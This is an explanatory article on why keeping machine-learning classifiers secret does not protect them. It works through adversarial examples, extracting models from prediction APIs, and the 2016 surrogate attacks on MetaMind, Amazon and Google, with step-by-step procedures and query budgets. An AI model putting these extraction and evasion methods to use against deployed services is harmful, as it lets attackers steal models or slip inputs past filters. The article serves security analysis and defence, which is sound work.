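# Why keeping a machine-learning model secret does not make it secure

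## What is hidden when a model is kept secret, and what stays visible

Security through obscurity is the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. Many operators of machine-learning models do this by running the model on their own servers and letting customers see only the answers to the inputs they send. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) gives two reasons for this secrecy. A good model is a valuable trade secret, and people also believe that hiding it makes it safer, since anyone who has the whole model can easily build inputs that get past a spam or abuse filter, and can sometimes extract private training data. Companies have also mostly preferred to hide how they collect data, train and fine-tune, according to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025).

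The commercial reason for keeping a model secret is sound enough, but the safety reason is doubtful. To judge it, readers need some idea of what a model is, how an attacker fools one, and exactly what the operator has hidden.

### A classifier, and how to fool it

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. Training adjusts numbers inside it called weights. The simplest kind is a linear classifier, which could, for example, tell handwritten 3s from 7s in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each image is a list x of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each value by its own weight from a list w, then adds the products and a constant b to get a score z = w·x + b. A positive score means 7 and a negative one means 3. The formula 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the score into a probability that the image is a 7, so a score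 of −3 gives about 5%, and the classifier answers "3".

The loss measures how wrong an answer is. For a true 3, this classifier's loss is ln(1 + e^z), which comes to 0.05 when the score z is −3. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each quantity changes a little. Whoever trains the model takes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss, while an attacker takes it with respect to the pixels and adjusts those to raise the loss.

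In the linear case, the attacker's gradient for a true 3 is the list of weights times a positive number, so the attacker does best by brightening every pixel whose weight is positive and darkening every pixel whose weight is negative. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that if each of n pixels changes by ε and the weights have average size m, the score grows by εmn. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and steps of 0.1, that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 784 = 7.84. (This ignores pixels that are already fully black or white and can change in only one direction.) The image that scored −3 now scores 4.84. The classifier reports a 7 with 99% probability, although no pixel has changed by more than a tenth of its range and a person still sees a 3. An input like this, changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it, is called an adversarial example.

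Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.28, one twenty-eighth as much as in the attack. The attacker's advantage comes entirely from knowing the signs of the 784 weights, and approximate knowledge of a hidden model can be enough. If the weights are equal in size, an attacker who gets three quarters of the signs right still moves the score by 3.92, which is enough to turn this 3 into a 7.

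The attacker does not always need a step as large as 0.1. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that a linear score is exactly reversed by a step of twice the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Ignoring the constant b, that is 6/78.4 in this example, or under 0.08 per pixel. The textbook also shows that adversarial examples exist for a linear classifier when the input lies further from the true boundary between the classes than from the classifier's boundary.

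Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss at the image and shifts each pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. On the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper "maxout" network to 89.4%. People can still read the digits after a shift this large because MNIST images are nearly pure black and white. In these tests the attacker had the model's gradient, which an operator hopes to withhold by keeping the model secret.

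### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers had to decide what to hide long before machine learning existed. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire*, which set out six requirements for an army's cipher. Two of them are that the system must not require secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without trouble, and that the correspondents can change the key at will. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, in which security must lie only in the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public.

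Kerckhoffs had practical reasons. He used "the secret" to mean the tables, code dictionaries and machines, which so many people handle that any engagement may expose them, even if every clerk is loyal. He wanted military schools to teach the method openly, partly because officers who had learned to break ciphers would stop making the mistakes that reveal keys. He disagreed with some of his contemporaries, who thought a cipher only had to hold for three or four hours because orders soon go out of date. He argued that some messages matter for longer than a day, and that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every later one in the same key.

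The American mathematician Claude Shannon made the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), that the enemy knows the system. He called it "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic". In his theory, a key protects a message because the sender chooses it from many possible keys and the enemy knows only the probability of each. A system with only one possible key therefore has no secrecy, however complicated it is.

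Another argument against secret designs is that friendly experts cannot inspect them. Park and Park (2026) built a game-theoretic model of this argument in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, which notes that AI companies now justify secrecy with reasoning similar to security by obscurity. In their model, equally skilled hackers choose which system to examine. Good hackers report flaws so they can be repaired, while bad hackers exploit them and usually gain more. Examining a closed system takes effort that examining an open one does not, so closed systems attract mainly hackers who expect a large reward, and these tend to be the bad ones. With enough hackers, bad ones are more likely to be the first to find flaws in closed systems than in open ones.

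The result depends on two assumptions. At least some good hackers must face no cost in examining open systems, and a reported flaw must lead to a repair. The second assumption fits software better than classifiers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that researchers quickly refuted most published defences against adversarial examples. A friendly report of an adversarial example therefore does not lead to a patch the way a software bug report does.

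### Can weights play the part of a key?

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a cipher's key to be secret, and a network's weights look somewhat like a key. A cipher uses a public algorithm and a secret key to turn messages into ciphertexts, much as a network uses a public architecture and secret weights to turn images into labels. An operator might argue that the weights are the key, so hiding them doesn't violate the principle.

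Carlini, Athalye and colleagues say that any secret in a defence must be easy to replace if it leaks, and that an attacker must not be able to extract information about it by querying the system. A model's weights are hard to replace, and queries can reveal information about them.

An operator can replace a leaked cipher key by generating another random number, but replacing leaked weights means training again, and closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Retraining may not restore the security lost in the leak. The new weights will be different but fit the same task, and Goodfellow and colleagues reported that models with different architectures, trained on different data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. So while an old key is useless against messages encrypted with a new one, an old adversarial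 example may still work after the operator retrains the model.

The attacker can also exploit the shared task. A model's weights depend on the task it was trained for, so anyone with similar images can train a surrogate, a model of their own that stands in for the target, the model under attack. A codebreaker can't do the same with a key, because it is drawn at random and can't be worked out by studying the world.

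Extraction is the other weak point. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov point out that designers build ciphers to keep the key hidden even from an enemy who can choose messages and see them encrypted, and that the field took decades to achieve this. Network designers aim for accuracy instead. An attacker can recover a linear classifier's weights by querying it, a weakness that would rule out a cipher. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) note that when such a model returns a probability p, the attacker can compute ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals w·x + b. Each query (an input and its answer) therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. The 3-versus-7 classifier has 785 unknowns, so 785 random images are almost certainly enough to determine them all.

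Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov list several limits to the comparison with ciphers. Cryptographers consider a cipher broken if someone can distinguish its output from random noise, a test that makes no sense for a classifier. A network also maps a large input to a small output, so many inputs share one output by design. Its arithmetic uses rounded real numbers, which in practice makes exact recovery of the weights much harder than the algebra suggests. These differences complicate the attacker's work, but they are no reason to expect weights to resist extraction.

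A classifier whose weights were drawn at random, as a cryptographic key is, would be useless and still fragile. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a step along the gradient produces adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights. The result shows that the fragility does not require a flaw in training and that hiding the weights does not remove it. It does not show that hidden random weights leak, because the theorem assumes an attacker who can compute the gradient.

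A few researchers have tried to add a proper key instead. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, put a secret transformation in front of a classifier and assume that the attacker knows the architecture, has the training data and can see the output for every input. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) also scrambles the input with a key, but it assumes that the attacker never sees the model's outputs under the correct key. That assumption fails for a public service, which gives those outputs to every customer. Changing the key also means retraining the model. *Sitatapatra* (2019) embeds keys inside the network so that adversarial examples made on one copy fail on a copy with another key. It suggests a separate key for each bank that buys a camera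 system, but says that one per unit would be impractical for cheap mass-market devices. These designs at least come with a small, defined secret and a statement of what the attacker may know, which plain hidden weights lack.

### Four things an operator may be hiding

"The model is secret" can mean several things, and one can fail while another holds.

The weights are the easiest to hide, because nobody needs them to use the service, but they can still be leaked or stolen. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) mentions an insider who leaks the model and a device owner who reverse-engineers the software on the device. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds theft by anyone from amateur hackers to states, and notes that some developers have made no public commitments on securing weights.

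A model's input-output behaviour is the full set of inputs matched with the answers the model gives. Each answer an operator sells reveals one of these pairs. The operator can charge more, cap the number of queries or round the probabilities, but cannot withhold the behaviour entirely and still run a service. Even cryptographic methods that let a customer obtain a prediction without seeing the model do not hide what the predictions reveal.

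The attacker mainly wants to know the directions in which the model is sensitive. In the linear case, these are the signs of the 784 weights. An outsider can find them without seeing the weights, by changing one pixel at a time and watching the probability. Conversely, an operator can publish every weight and the directions may still be hard to find, because the model's gradient is useless to an attacker. This condition is known as gradient masking. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to a given attacker as the gap between its true worst-case risk and the risk that this attacker measures. If 90% of images have an adversarial example within the permitted change and an attack finds one for only 10%, the obscurity is 80 percentage points. A better attack can eliminate that gap without any change to the model.

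Finally, a developer may try to hide the existence or type of a defence. Some papers claimed only that their defence was safe against an attacker who did not know it was there. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) dismisses this claim as not useful, since even an attacker without the weights may well know that a defence is in place. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues add that Carlini and Wagner considered such an attacker in a 2017 paper only to show that some defences fail even then, and now regret not saying so plainly.

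### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and code, including any defence. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's answers to queries. How much an answer reveals depends on whether it includes probabilities or only the chosen class, known as a hard label. Four of the five commercial and open-source services that Tramèr and colleagues reviewed in 2016 returned confidence scores. Some papers use the term "no-box" when the attacker has no access to the target at all.

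| Access | What the attacker gets | What that means for the 3-versus-7 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, code and defence | Read the 784 signs directly |
| Black-box with probabilities | A number for each query | Solve for all weights with 785 queries |
| Black-box with hard labels | "3" or "7" for each query | Search for inputs where the answer flips; one bit per query at most |
| No queries | Nothing from the target | Train a surrogate on similar digits and hope that its signs mostly agree |

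Returning only labels, without probabilities, slows an attacker but does not stop them. When Tramèr and colleagues extracted multiclass linear models and neural networks from labels alone, they needed up to 100 times as many queries as with probabilities. Their label-only copies still matched the target on more than 99% of the input space for several kinds of model.

Papers use these labels loosely, and "grey-box" covers anything in between. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore proposes that any convincing test should give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. White-box tests are more informative because a model that truly withstands an attacker who sees everything will also withstand one who sees less, whereas surviving a black-box attack does not show that a model would survive a white-box one. *Adversarial Alignment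 for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) calls white-box tests the most common choice in the field because they permit the strongest attacks.

### Three uses of the word "distillation"

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn more from probabilities than from plain labels. For example, if the teacher gives an image a 70% probability of being a 7 and a 25% probability of being a 1, the student can learn that this 7 looks a bit like a 1.

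The same training method, distillation, is used to compress models, to copy them and to try to protect them. A firm can distil its own large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. An outsider can distil a rival's model by training on its answers, a form of extraction that reproduces the model's behaviour but does not reveal its exact weights. In defensive distillation, proposed as a protection in 2016, the owner distils a model into a new one to flatten its gradients.

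## Experiments that copied a hidden classifier from its answers

An outsider can train a copy of a hidden classifier on its answers. Because they can read the copy's weights, they can compute its gradients, use those to make adversarial examples, and send the examples to the original. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) reports doing this to classifiers running on other companies' servers, and describes the attack as the first practical demonstration of its kind.

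These experiments assumed a weak attacker, who sees only hard labels, knows nothing about the target's architecture or training data, and starts with at most a small set of images. Earlier attacks needed either the model's internals or a large labelled dataset.

### Training a surrogate from labels

An attacker has to pick a few thousand images that reveal as much as possible about the classifier, because there are too many possible inputs to ask for the label of each one. A 28 by 28 image with 256 brightness levels per pixel has 256^784 possible versions, a number with 1,889 digits.

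Papernot and colleagues tried training surrogates on Gaussian noise, which looks like television static, but the surrogates failed to learn. They thought the likely reason was that noise looks nothing like the inputs the target normally receives. Random images were enough to solve the linear 3-versus-7 classifier, but there the attacker had probabilities, and the classifier applied the same 784 weights to static and digits. A deep network can behave quite differently on the two, so its labels for static may reveal very little about where it separates 3s from 7s.

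The method that worked starts with a few realistic images and adds to them in rounds:

1. The attacker collects a small starting set, for example ten images of each digit.
2. The attacker picks an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network, a standard type for images.
3. The attacker queries the target for the label of every new image.
4. The attacker trains the surrogate from scratch on all the labelled images.
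5. The attacker makes one new image from each image in the set, adds the new ones, and goes back to step 3.

The new images in step 5 come from this formula:

x_new = x + λ · sgn(∇F_c(x))

Here c is the class that the target gave to image x, F_c(x) is the surrogate's probability for that class, and ∇F_c(x) lists how fast this probability changes with each pixel. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each rate, so every pixel moves up or down by the same amount λ, which was 0.1 in most tests. The table of these rates for all classes and pixels is the surrogate's Jacobian matrix, so the researchers named the technique Jacobian-based dataset augmentation.

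Suppose the target labels an image "7". The attacker uses the surrogate's gradient to find which pixels count towards a 7, brightens those by 0.1, darkens the others, and queries the target with the result. If the target labels the new image "3", the surrogate weighted some of those pixels wrongly, and the next round of training corrects it. The researchers reasoned that a surrogate needs more labelled examples where the output varies quickly. They wanted its boundaries between classes to roughly match the target's, and cared less about how many digits it classified correctly.

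The step in the formula is the fast gradient sign step with its sign reversed. A positive λ makes the surrogate more confident in the target's label, whereas the attack makes it less confident. Flipping the sign of λ every few rounds gave better surrogates, possibly because after several steps in one direction many pixels are already pure black or white and cannot go further that way.

### Counting the queries

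Each round doubles the set, and each image requires one query. Starting from 100 images, six rounds take 100 × 2^6 = 6,400 queries. Ten rounds take 102,400, which might exceed a service's quota or attract attention.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, reduced this number with reservoir sampling, which draws a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. The set doubles as before for three rounds, reaching 800 images. Each later round draws only 400 images from the set and makes new versions of those.

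To draw them, the attacker fills 400 places with the first 400 images and then goes through the rest of the list. For the 401st image, the attacker picks a random whole number from 1 to 401. If the number is 400 or less, the new image replaces the image in the place with that number. The 402nd image gets a number from 1 to 402, and so on. Every image is equally likely to be selected, with a chance of one half in a set of 800 and one third in a set of 1,200. Ten rounds now take 100 × 2^3 + 400 × 7 = 3,600 queries.

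Reservoir sampling makes the surrogate slightly worse. In a test against a neural network trained on MNIST, the basic method produced a surrogate that gave the same label as the target on 78% of test digits. Alternating the sign of λ raised this to 89%. Adding reservoir sampling lowered it to 83%, which was still better than the basic method and required far fewer queries.

How well the surrogate networks matched a target also depended on the target's type. With both refinements, they matched roughly 77% to 83% of the labels from four kinds of classifier, including neural networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which look up the most similar training image. They matched only about 48% of the labels from a decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no tests on single pixels. Papernot and colleagues suggest that this is because a decision tree's output jumps instead of changing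 smoothly.

### The attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

MetaMind trained and hosted neural networks for customers. The researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and after 36 hours they had access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They could send it images and get labels back, but could not see its architecture, weights or how MetaMind had trained it.

The researchers built two surrogates. One started from 150 digits in MNIST's test set, which MetaMind had not used for training. The other started from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, to test whether the attack worked only because MNIST's test and training digits resemble each other. After six rounds, the first surrogate classified 81.20% of test digits correctly and the second 67.00%.

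The researchers then ran the fast gradient sign method on each surrogate, using 10,000 test digits and ε = 0.3, and sent the altered images to MetaMind. Its classifier misclassified 84.24% of the images from the first surrogate and 78.72% of those from the second. The errors followed a pattern. At ε = 0.25 the classifier read 89% of the altered 3s as 8s, and at larger values of ε it read most digits as 4s or 8s.

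A second test used photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, with a target that ran on the researchers' own machine. The surrogates started from 500 or 1,000 images, and between 64.24% and 69.03% of their adversarial examples transferred at ε = 0.3. The researchers had rescaled these photographs by their standard deviation, so an ε of 0.3 here is not comparable to the same value for the digits.

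They also attacked two models, each about 92% accurate, that they had trained on MNIST through Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services. Amazon's service returned probabilities as well as labels, but the researchers used only the labels. Their surrogates were neural networks and logistic regression, which extends the linear classifier of the 3-versus-7 example to ten classes. The table gives the share of 10,000 adversarial digits, again at ε = 0.3, that each service misclassified.

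| Queries | Amazon, network surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, network surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with alternating λ and sampling | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The researchers consulted Amazon's documentation to explain the result and found that its model was a logistic regression. That probably helps explain why the logistic surrogate did better than the network at 800 queries. The attack also worked on Google's model, although the researchers never found out what kind of model it was.

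### How good does the copy have to be?

The second MetaMind surrogate misclassified a third of ordinary digits, yet its adversarial examples fooled a much more accurate classifier almost four times out of five. An attacker can use an inaccurate surrogate as long as enough of its gradient's signs match the target's. Matching three quarters of them was enough in the 3-versus-7 example.

A plain logistic regression on these images has 7,850 weights, counting the constants. A label that picks one of ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits of information, so the 800 labels in the Amazon experiment carry under 2,700 bits, about a third of a bit per weight. That is too little to work out the weights to any useful precision, but it was enough to mislead the model on 96% of the altered images.

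Papernot and colleagues went further and concluded that there is "no strong correlation" between a surrogate's accuracy and how well its examples transfer. They based this on three surrogates in the traffic-sign test, where one with 60% accuracy did as well as or better than two with 71%. That is a small sample, and the results of their digit experiments suggest otherwise. They trained nine surrogates of different architectures against one target, with accuracies from 69% to 83% and transfer rates from 43% to 76% at ε = 0.4. The correlation between accuracy and transfer rate works out at about 0.88, and it stays above 0.8 without the surrogate that shared the target's architecture. The three surrogates without convolutional layers had both the lowest accuracy and the lowest transfer rates.

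A poor copy can still be a good surrogate, so a surrogate's low accuracy does not show that the attack has failed. On the same task, though, a better copy usually makes a better surrogate, so an operator who makes copying harder may reduce the damage somewhat.

### Limits of the 2016 tests

The perturbations would be obvious in most photographs, because an ε of 0.3 shifts every pixel by up to 30% of its range. Success also depended heavily on ε. Against a target on the researchers' own machine, transfer rose from 22.35% at ε = 0.25 to 85.22% at ε = 0.5. The higher figure means little, because a shift of 0.5 is enough to turn a black-and-white image uniform grey.

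The percentages also include images that the target would have got wrong without any attack. These make up about 5% of test digits for MetaMind and 8% for Amazon and Google, too few to change the conclusion.

More importantly, the researchers attacked models in their own accounts. This was the responsible way to run the test, and they also told all three companies. The attack did not use the training images, but the researchers had uploaded them, so they knew the task, the classes and the image format. An attacker facing a stranger's fraud filter might not know the classes or which inputs the filter uses. No one was trying to catch the researchers, either. They argue that attackers could avoid detection by spreading their queries over many accounts, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The hosted models also had no defences. The same paper's tests of defended models belong with the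 experiments on hidden gradients.

The most serious doubt is whether the method works on harder images. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, tested the 2016 algorithm as a baseline on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With 150,000 hard-label queries and ε = 8/255, about a tenth of the step used on the digits, at most 10.76% of its adversarial examples fooled the target. They may have tuned the baseline less carefully than their own method, but the drop from 84% is too large for that to explain all of it. On this evidence, the 2016 algorithm is a weak attack on photographs when the changes have to be small.

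### Surrogates without real images

In later work, some attackers queried the target with real but unrelated photographs. Others used no real images, an approach called data-free extraction.

The usual data-free attack adds a second network, a generator, which turns random numbers into images. The attacker trains the surrogate to match the target's answers on these images, and trains the generator to produce images on which the two models' answers differ. Each new batch therefore concentrates on what the surrogate has not yet learned. Training the generator requires the target's gradient, which is hidden. The attacker can estimate it by changing an image slightly, querying the target again and comparing the answers, but this multiplies the number of queries.

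The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) traces this line of work from MAZE (2021), which estimates gradients in this way, to DFMS-HL (2022), which needs only hard labels. It then covers more recent attacks whose generators borrow from diffusion models, the networks behind most current image generators. The surrogate's accuracy can fluctuate during an attack as the generator's images change. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) tries to fix this by training the generator to adapt quickly from one round to the next.

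These attacks had the same problem as the 2016 experiment with Gaussian noise. *DiMEx* (2026) points out that the attacker wastes early queries because a generator with random initial weights produces pure noise. It instead starts from a diffusion model that can already generate realistic pictures.

Shi and colleagues used a simpler method with the same goal. They prompted Stable Diffusion, an off-the-shelf diffusion model, with "a photo of a" followed by each class name, and generated 200,000 images per dataset. Because each prompt named the class, they could train a surrogate on these images before querying the target. They then selected a balanced sample of the images, queried the target for one hard label per image, and trained the surrogate further on those labels.

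On CIFAR-10, where the target was 93.92% accurate, the surrogate reached 80.6% with no queries, about 81.5% with 5,000, and 87.86% with 200,000. Almost all of its accuracy therefore came from public knowledge of what ships and frogs look like. Limiting queries cannot remove that knowledge, because the attacker has it before contacting the service. When the researchers skipped the first stage and trained only on the 5,000 labelled images, accuracy dropped to 47.9%.

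Older data-free attacks scored between 10% and 13% with the same 5,000 queries, and guessing would score 10%. That comparison puts the older attacks at a disadvantage, because their designers meant them to use far more queries. But Shi and colleagues also report a lead of at least 20.8 points when they allowed the older attacks up to 500,000 queries.

Fooling the target took more queries than imitating it. With 150,000 hard labels and ε = 8/255, 70.79% of the adversarial examples built on the copy also fooled the target. When the target returned probabilities instead of hard labels, 98.68% did. Withholding probabilities therefore gives some protection, but the attack still succeeds more than two-thirds of the time.

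In the study, attacks built on a more accurate surrogate did not always transfer better to the target. During the first stage, before any queries, the attack success rate rose quickly over the first five passes through the synthetic images and then slowly fell, while the surrogate's accuracy kept improving. Once the attacker started querying, accuracy and attack success rose together. Learning more from the target therefore seems to make a surrogate's attacks more successful.

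The method also works on larger tasks, though less well. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the surrogate reached 60.51% accuracy with 150,000 queries, compared with 79.89% for the target. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of a standard photograph collection, it reached 45.97% with 200,000 queries, compared with 64.55% for the target.

### What a surrogate costs now

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers. Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries and at most one query per image in the target's training set. Data-free attacks usually needed millions of queries, or at least 100 per training image. Shi and colleagues' attack used few queries relative to the size of the training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 5,000 queries come to one for every ten images, and the 150,000 queries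 for the transfer attack come to three per image.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, on Amazon and Google | 100 real digits | 800 to 6,400 |
| Most attacks in Oliynyk and colleagues' review | Real images, often unrelated to the task | Under 50,000 |
| Typical data-free attacks | No images | Millions |
| Shi and colleagues, to imitate a CIFAR-10 model | Class names and a public image generator | 5,000 |
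| Shi and colleagues, to fool it | Class names and a public image generator | 150,000 |

These query counts show how many queries the attackers used, and some attacks may have needed fewer. There is no theoretical minimum to compare them with. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), current theory does not establish how far an attacker can extract a model under given constraints. An operator who sets a query limit is therefore basing it on the best attack published so far.

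A public image generator has learned from real photographs, so an attack that relies on one still uses real data indirectly, as Oliynyk and colleagues note. Such an attack works for ships and frogs because the generator was trained on many images of them, but a suitable generator may not exist for every task. In specialised fields, attackers can instead use real images from a related source. *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) did this with medical-imaging classifiers, using few queries and only hard labels. Its method trained the surrogate on unlabelled images as well as those the target had labelled, and outperformed earlier attacks.

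The evidence is thinner for large, modern classifiers. Of the 47 papers in Oliynyk and colleagues' review, 45 used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, and attacks generally do better on MNIST than on harder tasks. None of the papers tested an attack on a vision transformer, one of the architectures that now lead on CIFAR-10. Transfer rates are also hard to compare between papers, because the limit on how much each pixel could change ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 across the 12 papers tabulated in the review.

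Still, imitating a model's behaviour has worked on much larger networks than recovering its weights from the same kind of answers. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) recovered weights from hard labels on networks just 16 units wide, while Shi and colleagues' surrogates imitated a standard 34-layer image network.

Many deployed services limit the number of queries, which could well stop an attack that needs millions. Stopping an attacker who spreads 5,000 queries over several accounts is much harder to do without also blocking ordinary customers.

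## Measurements of how attacks carry over between models

Some attackers cannot query the target before they attack it. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues give the example of a malware author who wants to evade a victim's detector but cannot send it test files. This attacker cannot train a surrogate on the target's answers, the method Papernot and colleagues used against MetaMind. The attacker can still train a surrogate on similar data with the true labels, and hope that its adversarial examples transfer to the target.

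Attacks carried over from other models work very well against ordinary image classifiers, even when the owner reveals nothing. They work much less well against classifiers built to resist adversarial examples, where secrecy gives some measurable protection.

### Why an attack on one model fools another

In the 3-versus-7 example, an attack built from a surrogate with three quarters of the signs right moves the score by 3.92 instead of 7.84, because the 196 wrong pixels cancel out 196 of the 588 correct ones. In general, if a fraction q of the signs are right, the attack moves the score by (2q − 1) × 7.84. The image's score started at −3, so 543 correct signs, or 69%, are enough to make the model classify it as a 7.

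Real weights differ in size, which usually helps the attacker, since a wrong sign on a small weight barely weakens the attack. Suppose the 196 wrong signs all belong to weights of size 0.02, while the other 588 weights are about 0.127, which keeps the average at 0.1. The score then moves by 7.06, or 90% as far as in the full attack. Something like this is likely in practice, because a surrogate will mostly get the sign wrong for pixels that hardly matter to the task.

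*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019) extends this reasoning to any classifier that has a gradient. For most of its analysis it measures a change by its straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An attacker who may move the image a distance ε does best, to a first approximation, by moving it along the surrogate's gradient. The target's loss then grows by about

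ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

Here g is the target's gradient, ‖g‖ is its length, and θ is the angle between the target's gradient and the surrogate's.

The length ‖g‖ measures the target's own vulnerability, since it determines how much damage a white-box attacker can do with a step of size ε. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it gives the fraction of the white-box damage that the transferred attack does. In the example with equal weights, the cosine is (588 − 196)/784 = 0.5, so the score moves half as far as in the white-box attack.

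This formula treats the loss as a smooth slope, but a deep network's loss can be bumpy, and an attacker who climbs the surrogate's loss may stop on a bump that the target's loss does not have. Demontis and colleagues therefore add a third quantity, the variability of the surrogate's loss. They train the surrogate several times on different samples of the same kind of data and measure how much its loss at a given image changes between runs. If it changes a lot, the attacker is probably exploiting quirks of one training set.

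### Testing the explanation on digits and malware

Demontis and colleagues tested how attacks carry over between classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the targets on 5,900 digits and the surrogates on 5,900 different ones, and never queried a target.

Two of the targets were linear support vector machines that differed only in how strongly training penalised large weights. Without an attack they misclassified 3% and 2% of digits. A white-box attack with ε = 1 raised the error to 96% for the weakly penalised model, but only to 19% for the strongly penalised one. An operator who compared only their accuracy without an attack would therefore miss a fivefold difference in their error under attack.

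The strongly penalised model was also the better surrogate. At ε = 2 (about 0.07 per pixel if spread evenly), its adversarial examples produced an average error of 69% across twelve targets, compared with 22% for those from the weakly penalised model. Training it on only a fifth of the digits (1,180) reduced that average only slightly, to 64%.

The researchers then checked whether alignment predicts transfer. For each pair of models, they compared the cosine with the error the transferred attack caused, as a fraction of the white-box error. The correlation was 0.91 for the digits and 0.69 for a second task, Android malware detection, where the attacker could add features to a malicious app but not remove any. Alignment therefore accounts for most of the variation on digits and just under half on malware. The neural networks in the digit test had only two hidden layers of 50 units, so the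 exact figures may not hold for large models.

The targets included random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradient for an attacker to follow. At ε = 1, examples made on the other models raised the forests' error on digits to roughly 50%, which is no better than guessing. One tree labelled an image as an 8 whenever a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much more robust on malware, where the attack changes only a few features and so does not affect most of the trees.

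### Shared features, and what remains in dispute

The formula explains why aligned gradients lead to transfer, but not why separately trained models would have aligned gradients. One well-known answer is that they learn the same features from the same kind of data. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) traces this account to a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues. That paper distinguishes robust features, which people can see, from non-robust features, which are too faint for people to notice but still correlate with the label.

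For example, if photographs of cats tend to contain a faint texture, a classifier trained on them will probably learn to rely on that texture, whatever its architecture. An attacker can then fool many classifiers at once by adding the texture to a photograph of a dog. If this account is right, hiding the model conceals little of what the attacker needs, because anyone can collect photographs that contain the texture.

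The shared-features account is compatible with the formula, since models that rely on the same faint patterns would have similar gradients. Researchers have not settled how much of transfer it explains. Djilani and colleagues list ten theories of transfer, including shared features, similar boundaries between classes, overlap between the regions where models fail, and the complexity of the surrogate. The evidence they tabulate for five of the ten comes only from undefended targets. Results also conflict on whether adversarial examples transfer better from flat parts of the loss, where a small shift barely changes the loss.

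Demontis and colleagues found substantial transfer between support vector machines, logistic regression, neural networks and random forests. This suggests that alignment between models comes more from their shared task than from their architecture, so an unusual secret architecture may do little to block transfer.

### Nine attacks on 181 models

The largest comparison so far is *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026). It concerns a small secret, whether the target model has a defence.

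The researchers gathered 92 undefended and 89 defended image classifiers. The defended ones came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models built to withstand adversarial examples, for instance by training on such examples with the correct labels (adversarial training). Eighteen models served as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. Nine attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. The attacker never queried the target but had a surrogate trained on the same public dataset, an advantage that many real attackers could not count on.

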